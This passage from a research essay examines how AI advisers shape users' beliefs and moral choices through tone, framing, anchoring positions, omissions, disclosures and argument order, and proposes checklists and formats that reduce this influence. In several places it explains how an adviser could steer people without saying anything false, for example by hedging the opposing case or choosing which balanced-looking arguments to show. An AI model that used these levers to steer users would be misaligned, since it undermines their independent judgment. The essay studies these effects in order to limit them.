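Here a is 1 if the AI supported the statement and −1 if the AI opposed it. Someone who went from 30 to 45 after reading a supportive answer has a belief shift of 15, even though they still disagree with the statement. The average shift was 10.6 points for hedged answers, 13.2 for assertive ones and 15.6 for neutral ones. Answers with more facts, figures and sources shifted beliefs by about 3.7 points more.

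The AI was always right about the factual claims, so much of this influence improved people's beliefs. But people also moved an average of 10.9 points on matters of opinion. They rated the influence of neutral and assertive answers almost equally (63 and 62 out of 100), so they apparently didn't notice that the neutral answers had moved them more.

An adviser could therefore weaken a counterargument without leaving anything out, by stating its own case plainly and introducing the other with "some might argue" or "it's possible that". A designer should require the same tone for both cases unless the evidence for one is weaker. Wu and colleagues tested only answers that took one side, so the size of this effect in a two-sided answer is unknown.

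In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) studied one-sided AI text on an otherwise balanced page. They showed 2,004 American adults 12 search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results emphasized benefits, four emphasized harms and four were neutral. Most people also saw an AI-written summary of these results that covered only the benefits or only the harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw the benefits summary were 0.25 standard deviations more favorable toward the topic, and those who saw the harms summary were 0.27 less favorable.

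The adviser gap was about half a standard deviation, even though everything in the summaries was also in the results. The experiment shows that an adviser can't make up for a one-sided answer by placing it among balanced links. It didn't test whether a balanced summary would have had less influence, because no summary covered both sides.

### Choosing the middle

A two-sided answer can also influence people through the positions it places on each side. The psychologist Norman Anderson argued that people often combine pieces of information by averaging them. On this account, someone who hears two positions ends up at

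(w₀s₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) ÷ (w₀ + w₁ + w₂)

where s₀ is their starting opinion, s₁ and s₂ are the two positions, and each w is the weight they give to that item.

Suppose a user asks how much of their income they should give to charity. Their initial answer is 4 percent, and they give it the same weight as each position they hear. One adviser presents the cases for giving 1 percent and 10 percent, and the user settles on (4 + 1 + 10) ÷ 3 = 5 percent. Another adviser presents the cases for 10 percent and 40 percent, and the user settles on (4 + 10 + 40) ÷ 3 = 18 percent.

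Both advisers presented two sides and made the case for giving 10 percent, which was the demanding option in one conversation and the modest one in the other. The adviser gap is 13 percent of the user's income, even though neither adviser had to recommend anything, argue badly or say anything false. The user may feel especially independent because they rejected both positions and chose their own figure.

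Averaging doesn't always describe how people think. In the experiment with contrastive explanations, people had to choose between "true" and "false", so they couldn't settle on a middle position. People may also give little weight to a position they find absurd, which would keep an adviser from raising the average indefinitely by adding more extreme demands. In the survey experiments by Sniderman and Theriault, people who heard both frames followed their own values more closely, which simple averaging doesn't predict. Averaging is most plausible for questions of degree, such as how much to give, how severely to punish or how much present welfare to sacrifice for future people, especially when the user has no firm opinion.

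The adviser can reduce this influence by asking for the user's own figure before it presents any positions. It can also explain why it chose those positions and say whether serious people hold views beyond them.

### Which forms reduce the adviser's pull

Leaving an objection unanswered tends to reduce an adviser's influence slightly, while answering it tends to increase that influence. Withholding the recommendation probably reduces influence too, as long as the adviser doesn't select evidence to support a hidden conclusion. The effect also depends on whether the adviser or someone else presents the opposing case.

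When the adviser writes both cases, it controls the quality of each and may get credit for fairness. Separate sources avoid this, but the adviser's verdict can outweigh them. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, adding ChatGPT's single explanation to the Wikipedia paragraphs increased the difference in the last column of the table from 25 to 44 points. That increase is uncertain because each group had only 16 people. However, the search experiment by Xu and colleagues also suggests that people rely on a convenient summary even when other sources are in front of them. A separate opposing case therefore needs to be about as prominent and as easy to read as the adviser's answer.

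Separate sources can also answer each other. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, two language models defended opposite answers to questions about a text that the human judges couldn't see. The judges were right 88 percent of the time after reading the debates, compared with 60 percent without help. Those questions had correct answers, so one debater had the advantage of defending the correct one, which may not be the case with a moral question. But in any debate, someone else can reply when an adviser answers an objection.

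For the question about charity, an adviser could ask for the user's own figure, then recommend 10 percent and explain why. It would also show a case for giving much more and a case for giving less, each written by someone who believes it and about as long as the adviser's own. If the user asks how the adviser would answer those cases, it can explain, and then show how their supporters would respond. Nobody has tested this combination, and people who want a quick answer may not read that far.

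## Disclosing what the advice left out

An adviser can argue both sides of a question fairly and still omit the consideration that would have settled it. Suppose someone writes, "I saw my best friend's husband kissing another woman. Should I tell her?" The adviser recommends telling her, because friends owe each other honesty and she may want to leave him. It also gives the counterargument that the news will hurt and that she may resent whoever brings it. It doesn't mention that the couple may have an open marriage, or that the person asking could speak to the husband first.

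Some omissions are unavoidable, since even when allowed 1,000 words, language models gave at most 58 percent of the arguments on a debater's list. An omission disclosure tells users about these gaps. They need it partly because they mostly don't notice the gaps themselves.

### Missing branches

A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe their 1978 test of whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. They showed college students a tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged on each branch.

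Other students saw a tree with three of the branches removed. The missing problems still stop cars, so their share should have moved to "all other problems". The researchers later repeated part of the experiment with professional mechanics. The last three columns give the average share that people assigned to "all other problems", and what it should have been on the pruned tree:

| Who judged | Branches removed | Full tree | Pruned tree | Should have been |
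|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, "all other problems" should have grown by 39 points but grew by 6.2, so students moved only 16 percent of the missing share to that category. They assigned the rest to the branches they could see. The instructions' general warning that the listed categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" did little to prevent this, even though the form had a line for the remainder.

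The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved 41 percent of the missing share, though only 29 of them took part. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who know more about a subject correct more for missing branches, but not completely.

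Psychologists call this insensitivity omission neglect, and the obvious explanation is that people forget what they can't see. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* offers another explanation. People may start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little for what they know. The starting share is 14 percent with seven categories and 25 percent with four. If so, how an adviser divides a question also influences people. Splitting "the effect on her family" into three categories would give it more weight than leaving it as one.

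A second study by Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a pruned tree also thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. Similarly, an adviser that lists only two of five drawbacks of telling the friend might make telling her seem safer overall.

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which people had to form beliefs from information that someone had selected. Some fully corrected for the selection, but many answered exactly as if the information they hadn't seen did not exist. An average effect can therefore hide two very different groups of users.

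### Whether silence reveals bad news

In 1981 the economist Paul Milgrom and others argued that a rational audience treats silence as bad news, which forces almost everyone to disclose.

Suppose a website recommends a charity and knows the charity's audit grade, which is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The site can hide the grade but can't lie about it, and it wants donors to think as well of the charity as possible. If donors assume that a hidden grade is average, or 3, the site will publish any 4 or 5. A hidden grade must then be 1, 2 or 3, which averages 2, so the site gains by publishing a 3. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so it publishes a 2 as well. At the end of this process, which economists call unraveling, only the worst grade stays hidden, and donors who follow the reasoning assume a hidden grade is a 1.

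A World Economic Forum article (2015) suggests that banning lies could be enough to produce high rates of disclosure. But it notes that voluntary disclosure is far from complete in practice, partly because the theory behind this prediction assumes very sophisticated customers.

Sah and Read, in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, list five assumptions behind the argument. All are plausible for the charity's grade, but moral advice violates every one:

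| Assumption | Charity grade | Advice about the friend |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser has the information and can't misrepresent it | The site has seen the grade | The adviser may never have thought of an open marriage, and can state a consideration feebly without lying |
| Disclosure is free | It takes one number | Every addition makes the answer longer |
| Everyone agrees what counts as good news | 5 is better than 1 | The couple's young children could be a reason to tell her or a reason not to |
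| Everyone knows the possible values | 1 to 5 | Nobody has a complete list of relevant considerations |
| Everyone knows that the other four hold | The rules are public | The user can't tell a deliberate omission from an oversight |

The fourth failure may be the most damaging. A donor who sees no grade at least knows that a grade exists, but the person asking about the friend has no sign that anything was left out.

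People are lenient about missing information even when they can see that it is missing. Sah and Read had 493 online participants imagine choosing a doctor from patient ratings out of 100, with one of the five ratings missing. Participants guessed that the missing rating was 77.0 if the researchers had removed it at random and 75.9 if the doctor "did not provide" it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the doctor "refused to provide" it, they guessed 70.4, still far above the worst possible rating.

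In a second experiment, with 1,104 people, ratings for trustworthiness ran from 51 to 99. People who learned that a doctor had scored 52 put their likelihood of choosing that doctor at 35 out of 100. Those who read that the doctor had refused to give the rating put it at 49. A doctor with a very low rating would do better to refuse openly than to reveal it. If the profile left the rating out, people responded about as they did to a doctor rated 75, the middle of the range. In later experiments, people assumed the worst only when the refusal was very conspicuous and they could compare several doctors side by side.

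### Four disclosures for one answer

Since users can't be relied on to interpret silence, the adviser has to say something. It could add any of these to its advice about the friend:

- A list of omitted considerations: "I left out that they may have an open marriage, that you could talk to him first, and that they have young children."
- The rule it used to select: "I gave the two strongest reasons for telling her and the two strongest against. I took your account as given and didn't look for other explanations of what you saw."
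- Its interest or leaning: "My developer trained me to value honesty highly, so I lean toward telling people painful truths."
- A general warning: "I can be biased and may miss things that matter. Treat this as one opinion."

Only the list could change the user's mind immediately, if they happen to know that the marriage is open. The selection rule requires more work but applies more widely, because the user learns from it what kind of consideration to look for. It is also easy to get wrong, since a language model's account of how it chose may not match how it actually chose. A designer who wants a truthful statement should therefore build the rule into the software rather than ask the model afterward how it chooses.

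A user who is told which way the adviser leans knows which direction to correct in, but not how far. A general warning provides neither, though it is the easiest disclosure for a developer to attach to every answer. Researchers have mostly tested disclosures of interest and warnings of bias, so there is least evidence on the two kinds of disclosure that reveal the most about what was left out.

### Advisers who profit from a choice

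Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people estimate the value of a jar of coins, paying them more for accurate answers. Each received a suggestion from an adviser with better information. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was too high. Only some of the advisers who profited from high estimates had to disclose this in writing.

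Advisers exaggerated more when they had disclosed their conflict of interest, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) summarizes the results: advisers earned more with disclosure than without it, and the people they advised earned less. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports much the same when people estimated house prices in Pittsburgh.

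Some advisers expected listeners to discount their advice, so they exaggerated it to compensate. A smaller group toned theirs down for fear of seeming obviously biased. In another study, participants considered it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure, as if the listener became responsible once warned.

Something similar can happen with a language model, even if it has no conscience. If a developer trains it to get its recommendations accepted, and disclosure makes users resist them, the training will favor whatever overcomes that resistance. A designer should therefore compare both the advice and users' reactions with and without the disclosure.

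Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain ran an experiment in which people chose one of two dice to roll for prizes. About 92 percent of people in a pilot test preferred the clearly better die, but some advisers gained only if people picked the other. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52 percent of people followed the advice if the adviser didn't disclose this interest, and 81 percent did if the adviser disclosed it. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt more uncomfortable refusing it, since that might look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty or being unwilling to help the adviser. They were less likely to comply if an outside source secretly told them about the conflict of interest, if they chose in private, or if they had time to think.

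Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in laboratory tests that make the adviser's deliberate lying unrealistically obvious, and that these results may not apply where bias is unintentional. Many of an AI adviser's omissions are probably unintentional too.

Concern for its reputation might keep an adviser from slanting its advice. Deck and Tracy studied this with another coin-jar experiment in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is a weaker safeguard for moral advice, because someone who follows the advice may never find out whether it was slanted.

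### A chatbot with a disclosed interest

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (August 2026), Greubel, Guhling and Herweg tested disclosure with an AI adviser in an online experiment. Investors chose between two funds that tracked the same index but charged different fees. Given the amount each person had already decided to invest, one fund was certain to pay less, though this was hard to see. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini promoted one of the funds, chosen at random.

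Some investors saw a neutral "AI advisor". Others learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant representing the bank would receive a bonus that depended on which fund the investor chose. The table shows how many investors picked the better fund. Without advice, 63.7 percent did.

| Adviser | Promotes the better fund | Promotes the worse fund | Adviser gap |
|---|---|---|---|
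| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Human amateur, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |

The disclosure made no detectable difference. With about 300 investors in each group, the experiment can't rule out that disclosure weakened the push toward the worse fund by eight or nine points, but even that would leave most of the original 29-point push. The experiment also showed no sign of the extra compliance that human advisers produced in the dice experiment, perhaps because people worry less about insulting a chatbot.

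The effect may have been weak because investors didn't know which fund earned the bank its bonus. The disclosure didn't identify the fund, though they could have guessed that the bank's chatbot would recommend it. This can't be the whole explanation, because Greubel and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Salvi and colleagues in which persuasive chatbots led people to choose sponsored products, and explicitly disclosing the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the effect.

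### Warnings that reduce good influence

Warning people that an AI adviser is against their side can make it less persuasive. For their preregistered study, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on an issue, such as whether rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue for the consensus view without making anything up.

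Before the conversation, one group saw no warning. Another read that AI systems may still be biased despite their developers' efforts, and that they are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth". In a third group, Republicans read that ChatGPT's training data skewed liberal, and Democrats read that it skewed conservative. The last group read the same message plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photo of him beside a politician from the opposing party. For example, Republicans read about his donation to Joe Biden's campaign, and Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund.

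Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The strongest warning reduced the fall to 0.86 points, or by 28 percent (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The version without Altman reduced it by 23 percent. The general warning had almost no effect, which suggests that the small print under many chatbots' answers may not have much effect either.

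DiGiuseppe and Robison had the same model argue for the consensus in every conversation, but told some participants that the model leaned left and others that it leaned right. Both groups resisted it more. People who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more. But the chatbot was correcting their mistakes, at least by the standards of academic economists, and only 22 percent of them abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 34 percent of people who saw no warning. They were also less willing to have AI challenge their opinions again.

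A safeguard that makes people discount all advice equally reduces the adviser gap without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose a warning cut the neutral chatbot's influence in the fund experiment by 28 percent, whichever fund it promoted. About 81 percent of investors would pick the better fund when the chatbot promoted it, and 43 percent would when the chatbot promoted the worse one. The adviser gap would shrink from 53 points to 38. But if the chatbot promoted the better fund nine times out of ten, the warning would lower the share of investors who picked it from 82 to 77 percent.

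Nobody can run that calculation on moral questions, because there are no agreed answers to count. Discounting all advice equally would only leave people closer to the view they started with. A disclosure about the friend's marriage is more likely to help people tell good advice from bad if it includes the adviser's leaning toward honesty and assumption that the husband was deceiving his wife. The user can then ask whether this advice depends on either one.

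Warnings may also be less effective when the influence doesn't come as an argument. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an AI assistant whose suggested wording favored one side. The writers' attitudes moved toward that side, and telling them about the bias before or after they wrote did not prevent the shift. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants argued with a chatbot that tried to persuade them, but a suggested phrase gives people less to argue with.

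### Who selects the omissions

A list of omitted considerations is also selective. The adviser that left out the open marriage could disclose three other omissions and still not mention it. A biased adviser could list only omissions that are easy to dismiss, which would suggest that nothing important was missing. A second list, disclosing what the first left out, would have the same problem.

An honest list of omissions can also mislead, because a user who reads three of them may reasonably feel that nothing else is missing. The fault trees listed causes and included an explicit line for everything else, but people still gave the unlisted causes too little weight.

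One way to stop the regress is to fix the headings before anyone asks the question. Ben Shoshan, Lanir and Goldstein (2026) write that an absence means something only against a model of what should have been there, and a checklist supplies one. For moral advice it might ask:

1. Who is affected, and what does each of them want?
2. What promises or duties are involved?
3. What else could explain the facts as the user described them?
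4. What could the user do besides the options they mentioned?

Answering the third and fourth questions would have exposed both gaps in the advice about the friend. The adviser should answer every question, writing "I didn't consider this" where that is true instead of leaving a blank. In Sah and Read's second experiment, a labelled but empty box affected people no more than removing the whole row, while the words "did not provide" made them more wary.

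A checklist omits whatever its author forgot. An author who thinks only consequences matter might leave out promises, and every adviser using the checklist would then share the omission, so the adviser gap would look small. But because the checklist is public and the same for every answer, critics can notice a missing heading and add it, and the adviser can't choose different headings for conclusions it likes and conclusions it doesn't. The adviser still decides what to write under each heading.

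A second source can supply considerations that neither the adviser nor the checklist's author thought of. Cain and colleagues found in 2011 that people took a single piece of biased advice almost at face value, whether or not the adviser's conflict of interest was disclosed, but gave it less weight when they also had advice from someone with no conflict. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, the second piece of advice had this effect only if the first was clearly biased, both advisers' positions were disclosed, and the two arrived together. Moral advice seldom meets these conditions, because nobody can certify that a second adviser is unbiased about honesty or marriage.

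A second source can reveal a gap in the advice even if it is biased, as long as it leaves out different things. A designer can have two advisers list the relevant considerations separately, then show the user which ones appear on only one list.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both advisers missed, by a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the first adviser lists eight considerations, the second lists six, and four appear on both lists. The first adviser found four of the second's six, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all relevant considerations, there are 8 ÷ ⅔ = 12 in total. The two lists together contain ten, so both advisers missed about two.

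This estimate assumes that the advisers choose independently and that every consideration is equally easy to find. If two language models tend to miss the same considerations, their choices will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. A person who disagrees with the advice would therefore probably be a better second source than another model.

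## How many frames and counterarguments to show, and in what order

The order and length of an answer can steer people even if every part of it is fair. An adviser that worked through a checklist, described the choice in two ways and carefully set out the strongest counterargument would leave out very little, but few people would read to the end. What they read first would probably influence them most, and anything the adviser cut to save space wouldn't influence them at all.

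### Why early reasons count for more

According to query theory, someone choosing between two options searches memory for reasons to pick one, then for reasons to pick the other. The early reasons make later ones harder to think of, so people think of more reasons for the option they start with and tend to choose it. A frame affects the choice partly by changing which option they consider first. In the disease problem, "200 people will be saved" makes the certain program attractive, so people begin with reasons for it, whereas "400 people will die" makes it unpleasant, so they begin with reasons for the gamble.

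Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020), in *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, tested this with a version of the problem that put 720 lives at risk. Before choosing, 170 people typed their thoughts one at a time. They later labeled each thought as an advantage or disadvantage of one of the programs. The researchers scored the order of the thoughts:

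order score = 2(R − C) ÷ n

C is the median position of the thoughts that favor the certain program, R is the median position of those that favor the gamble, and n is the total number of these thoughts. If someone lists two reasons for the certain program and then two for the gamble, C is 1.5, R is 3.5 and the score is 2 × (3.5 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = 1. The opposite order scores −1. Scores averaged 0.40 with the gain wording and 0.14 with the loss wording, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. With a more vivid story about children with Ebola, the averages were 0.45 with the gain wording and 0.01 with the loss wording, a clearly significant difference.

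Wall and colleagues then told another 534 people which program's reasons to list first. When people began with the program their wording favored, the odds of choosing the certain program were 5.8 times as high with the gain wording as with the loss wording, compared with 2.0 times as high when they began with the other program. Those ratios correspond to differences of about 40 and 17 percentage points in the share of people choosing the certain program.

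*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 27 papers. Manipulating the order of people's reasons cut the frame's effect on their choices from d = 0.92 to d = 0.39. If we pick one random person from each framing group, as with moral judgments earlier, the chance that their choices differ in the direction of the frame falls from 74 to 61 percent, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The order and content of people's reasons explained only part of the framing effect, so reordering them should weaken a frame without removing it.

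The fall may also exaggerate how much an adviser could achieve. In the experiment by Wall and colleagues, the researchers imposed an order on both groups. When people in the first experiment listed thoughts freely, the frame gap was only 16 points, about the same as in the group that began with the other program. With the Ebola story, the gap was 30 points when people listed thoughts freely and about 38 or 15 under an imposed order, depending on the order. Some of the difference between the two orders may therefore come from starting with the favored option, which strengthens the frame. An adviser that words a choice in favor of one option and then opens with the reasons for it could strengthen the effect of its own wording.

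This suggests that an adviser whose wording or recommendation favors one option should counteract that lean by giving the reasons for the alternative first and its recommendation after them. Suppose a woman asks whether she should donate a kidney to a stranger. If the adviser describes donation as saving a life, it should begin with the reasons not to donate. If it instead describes donation as surgery she doesn't need, it should begin with the reasons to donate. If neither the wording nor the adviser favors an option, the designer should randomize the order, because a fixed order would push everyone the same way.

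The people in these experiments wrote their own reasons, so the effect could be weaker when an adviser supplies them. A shopping experiment suggests that order still matters for supplied text. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had 278 Americans rate four Amazon products after reading the descriptions. People then read an AI summary of each product's reviews and some of the actual reviews, in either order, and rated the product again after each. The researchers had reversed the verdict of some summaries, so the summaries and reviews sometimes disagreed.

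Whichever source came first anchored people's judgments. Reviews had a similar influence in either position, but AI summaries had less influence when they came after the reviews. If this applies to advice, a counterargument written by the AI may not undo the impression left by its recommendation, while an objection from a real person might. But the experiment didn't compare one AI text with another, and opinions about a dog leash are probably easier to change than opinions about duty.

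### Whether a long list backfires

If two opposing reasons are helpful, ten might seem better. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), found the opposite when people had to think of the reasons themselves. They studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was always likely once you know it happened. In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won and then listed two or ten ways the other side could have won. Those who knew the result estimated how likely it would have seemed if they hadn't known it:

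| What students knew and did | Estimated chance of that side winning |
|---|---|
| Did not know who won | 48% |
| Knew, and listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew, and listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew, and tried to list ten | 68% |

Trying to list ten alternatives made the bias worse, while listing two made no significant difference. Students asked for ten listed almost nine on average, but found the task much harder than those asked for two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone any other way.

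Follow-up experiments by members of the same group produced similar results. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election might have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, unless people blamed the difficulty of listing them on their own lack of knowledge. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* reports that even contracting the brow muscles while considering alternatives made the known outcome seem more likely. In *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, a different group, Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004), also concluded that considering alternatives seems to reduce bias if they come to mind easily.

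The evidence for the broader theory behind these results is mixed. The theory goes back to a 1991 study in which people who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled 6. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017), in *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?*, pooled many such studies and found a medium-sized effect, though how easy recall felt may not fully explain it.

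But Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021) found no effect when they repeated the 1991 study with 661 people. The original had 9 or 10 per group. The researchers also found no effect in three studies of eyewitnesses, even though participants usually did find the task harder when the researchers expected them to. *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) mentions another failed replication, in a large national sample. None of these studies repeated the hindsight experiments, but they give good reason to doubt that the backfire is reliable.

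When the adviser supplies the counterarguments, the user doesn't have to search for them, so this explanation for the backfire no longer applies. Flynn and Li, in *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, summarize three experiments by Ullrich Ecker and colleagues in which people read counterarguments to ambiguous claims. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief in the claims at least as much as two did. Irrelevant ones neither helped nor did harm. According to Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, the only study to test directly whether too many counterarguments backfire found no such effect. Both sources are probably describing the same study, so they may not be independent evidence. Still, an adviser can reasonably give several objections. If it asks users to think of their own, it should ask for two rather than ten.

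The number of arguments on each side can still influence people. An overview from the Rotman School of Management describes an experiment in which mock jurors read one, four or seven arguments from the prosecution and from the defense. Jurors moved toward either side when it presented more arguments. An adviser that gives six reasons for its view and two against it may therefore push people toward its view, even if the two opposing reasons are excellent. On questions of disputed value, a designer can require the same number of arguments and roughly the same number of words for each side.

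An adviser might meet this requirement by adding weak arguments to the shorter side, though it is unclear how much this would hurt that side. In *When Less is More*, adding a weak argument to a strong one seemed to make it less persuasive in one experiment, but not when the researchers repeated it. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) found that giving many arguments makes a source look more expert but also more determined to persuade.

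Persuaders often hear that they should use many arguments, whatever their quality, when an audience isn't motivated to read closely. Researchers have hardly ever repeated the classic study behind this advice. Radboud University's project *The quality and quantity of arguments*, which runs until June 2029, will repeat it four times.

### Demanding conversations

A long answer could also tire people and make them more vulnerable to its wording. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, January 2026) reports an experiment that analyzed the choices of 1,648 people after either a simple or a complex conversation with a chatbot. The simple conversation consisted of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person liked pop music. The complex one described musicians in terms of each other, for example saying that the third played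 as many shows as the second for half the first one's pay. People then had to remember the details of a fourth musician.

Each person then answered one of six choice problems. Three tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whichever option is described as the current one. Two of the framing effects were larger after the complex conversation. On a version of the disease problem, the effect rose from h = 0.21 to 0.73. If choices are near an even split, the gap in choices between the two frames rose from about 10 to 36 percentage points. On a choice between public transit and a car, with or without a message about sustainability, the gap rose from about 11 to 28 points under the same assumption.

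The other four choices showed no such increase. Describing the distance to a restaurant in miles or minutes had no significant effect after either conversation. Status quo bias appeared in choices about a budget and a college job, but was about equally strong after both conversations. It didn't appear in a choice about investments.

Even the two increases are uncertain. The framing choices had only about 46 people per group, and the confidence intervals that Pilli and Nallur printed are about half as wide as they should be for groups of that size and don't fit the study's own p-values. With intervals of the right width, both increases could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08 for the disease problem and 0.25 for transit). The extra mental effort came from memorizing facts about musicians, so the experiment doesn't show that reading a long list of counterarguments would have the same effect.

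Research on decision aids gives some direct support for showing less. In 2007, Ellen Peters and colleagues reported that people comparing hospitals understood more, and made better choices, when shown only the most important information. This fits with the confusion people felt when shown one treatment's benefit in four formats, and with users' complaints about the effort of dealing with AI devil's advocates. But people can fairly easily agree that death rates matter when choosing a hospital, whereas on a moral question, deciding which information is most important may largely determine the answer.

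### A reading budget

The debater's list in the study of argument salience had about nine arguments per topic. At 60 words each, nine arguments take 540 words, or two and a quarter minutes at 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed for an adult. If the adviser also answers each argument in 60 words, the reading time doubles to four and a half minutes. A second framing, a recommendation or a list of omissions would add to that.

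The nine main arguments about donating a kidney might be these:

- For: the recipient could gain years of life; the donor is very unlikely to die; one donation can start a chain of transplants; she would be living by her values.
- Against: surgery can cause complications; her remaining kidney could fail later; a relative might need a kidney one day; she would miss weeks of work; her family would worry.

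If she will read for one minute, she has time for four arguments of 60 words each. The adviser can choose two of the four arguments for donating in 6 ways and two of the five against in 10, which makes 60 answers that all look balanced. If it presents the recipient's extra years and the low risk of death, then the missed work and the worried family, declining looks selfish. If it presents the chain of transplants and her values, then the complications and the risk of kidney failure, donating looks reckless. An adviser can therefore give two arguments per side and still choose the answer that suits its view.

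It could keep all nine arguments by cutting each to about 26 words. That leaves little room to say how likely complications are or what happens to donors whose remaining kidney fails, so arguments that depend on evidence would lose the most.

Framings count toward the same word limit. Two framings of 40 words each, one 60-word argument on each side and a 40-word recommendation fill all 240 words. A third framing would mean dropping the recommendation or shortening an argument. Two framings is therefore a sensible limit for a one-minute answer, although the adviser can name others in a few words. Giving both halves of a statistic adds very few words and doesn't need to count as one of the two.

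Letting a language model shorten the material doesn't avoid the problem. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) warns that models may favor information from a particular part of their source, such as the beginning, and pass that emphasis on to readers. Selection can matter even when the system writes no arguments. *How Different, or Different How?* (2026) studied a dialogue system that only chose existing viewpoints for people to consider, and its ethics statement notes that choosing views close to the user's own and choosing views far from them can both have consequences.

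A designer can limit the adviser's freedom by setting the order of cuts in advance. The adviser could merge overlapping arguments first, then remove examples, and drop whole arguments only as a last resort. It could also list the arguments it dropped. Nine headings of eight words each come to 72 words, which take 18 seconds to read.

### When to show the other side

The adviser can also spread the material out, or wait until the user wants it. Each way of doing so can fail, and a designer can look for signs of this in how people use the adviser:

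| Format | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|
| Everything at once | People finish too quickly to have read it, or can explain only the side that came first |
| Layered, with details behind a short answer | Few people open the details, or they open only those for the side they favor |
| On request | Most people never ask, and those who do already doubted the advice |
| Spread over sessions | Views follow whichever side came last, or people don't return |
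| After a first view | People defend their first answer whatever they read, or move whichever way the adviser argues |

Showing everything at once has the best evidence, because competing messages canceled each other out in Chong and Druckman's experiments when people received them together. It is also the only format that doesn't rely on people to click, ask or come back. Its main drawback is length, but the answer may not need many parts. Schmid and Betsch ran six experiments on how to answer people who deny scientific findings, described in *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, and found no evidence that complex combinations of rebuttals worked better than simple ones.

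Many people read only the top of a layered answer. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it. In Kornowicz's experiment, many people who had to click to see the evidence didn't always open both sides. The strongest counterargument therefore belongs in the top layer, next to the recommendation, while sources and further examples can go underneath.

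Counterarguments shown only on request are even easier to miss. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a "devil's advocate button" on every post. Pressing it could bring up posts with a different view, have an AI write such a post, or notify volunteers willing to argue for that view. This is only a proposal, and experience with a voting-advice chatbot suggests that people may not use such a feature. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), some participants never realized they could ask the chatbot questions, even though its opening message invited them to.

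Suppose the adviser gap is 20 points, and reading a counterargument reduces it to 8. If only a quarter of users press the button, the average gap across all users is 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 20 = 17 points. The improvement could be even smaller, because the users who press it may be the ones who least needed a counterargument.

Spreading the arguments over several sessions makes each session shorter, but some arguments may never come up. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot often had no chance to argue about basic income, even though the researchers had added suggested economic topics to the homepage. An adviser that waits for a good moment to raise an objection would have the same difficulty. Whichever argument came last would also tend to have more influence.

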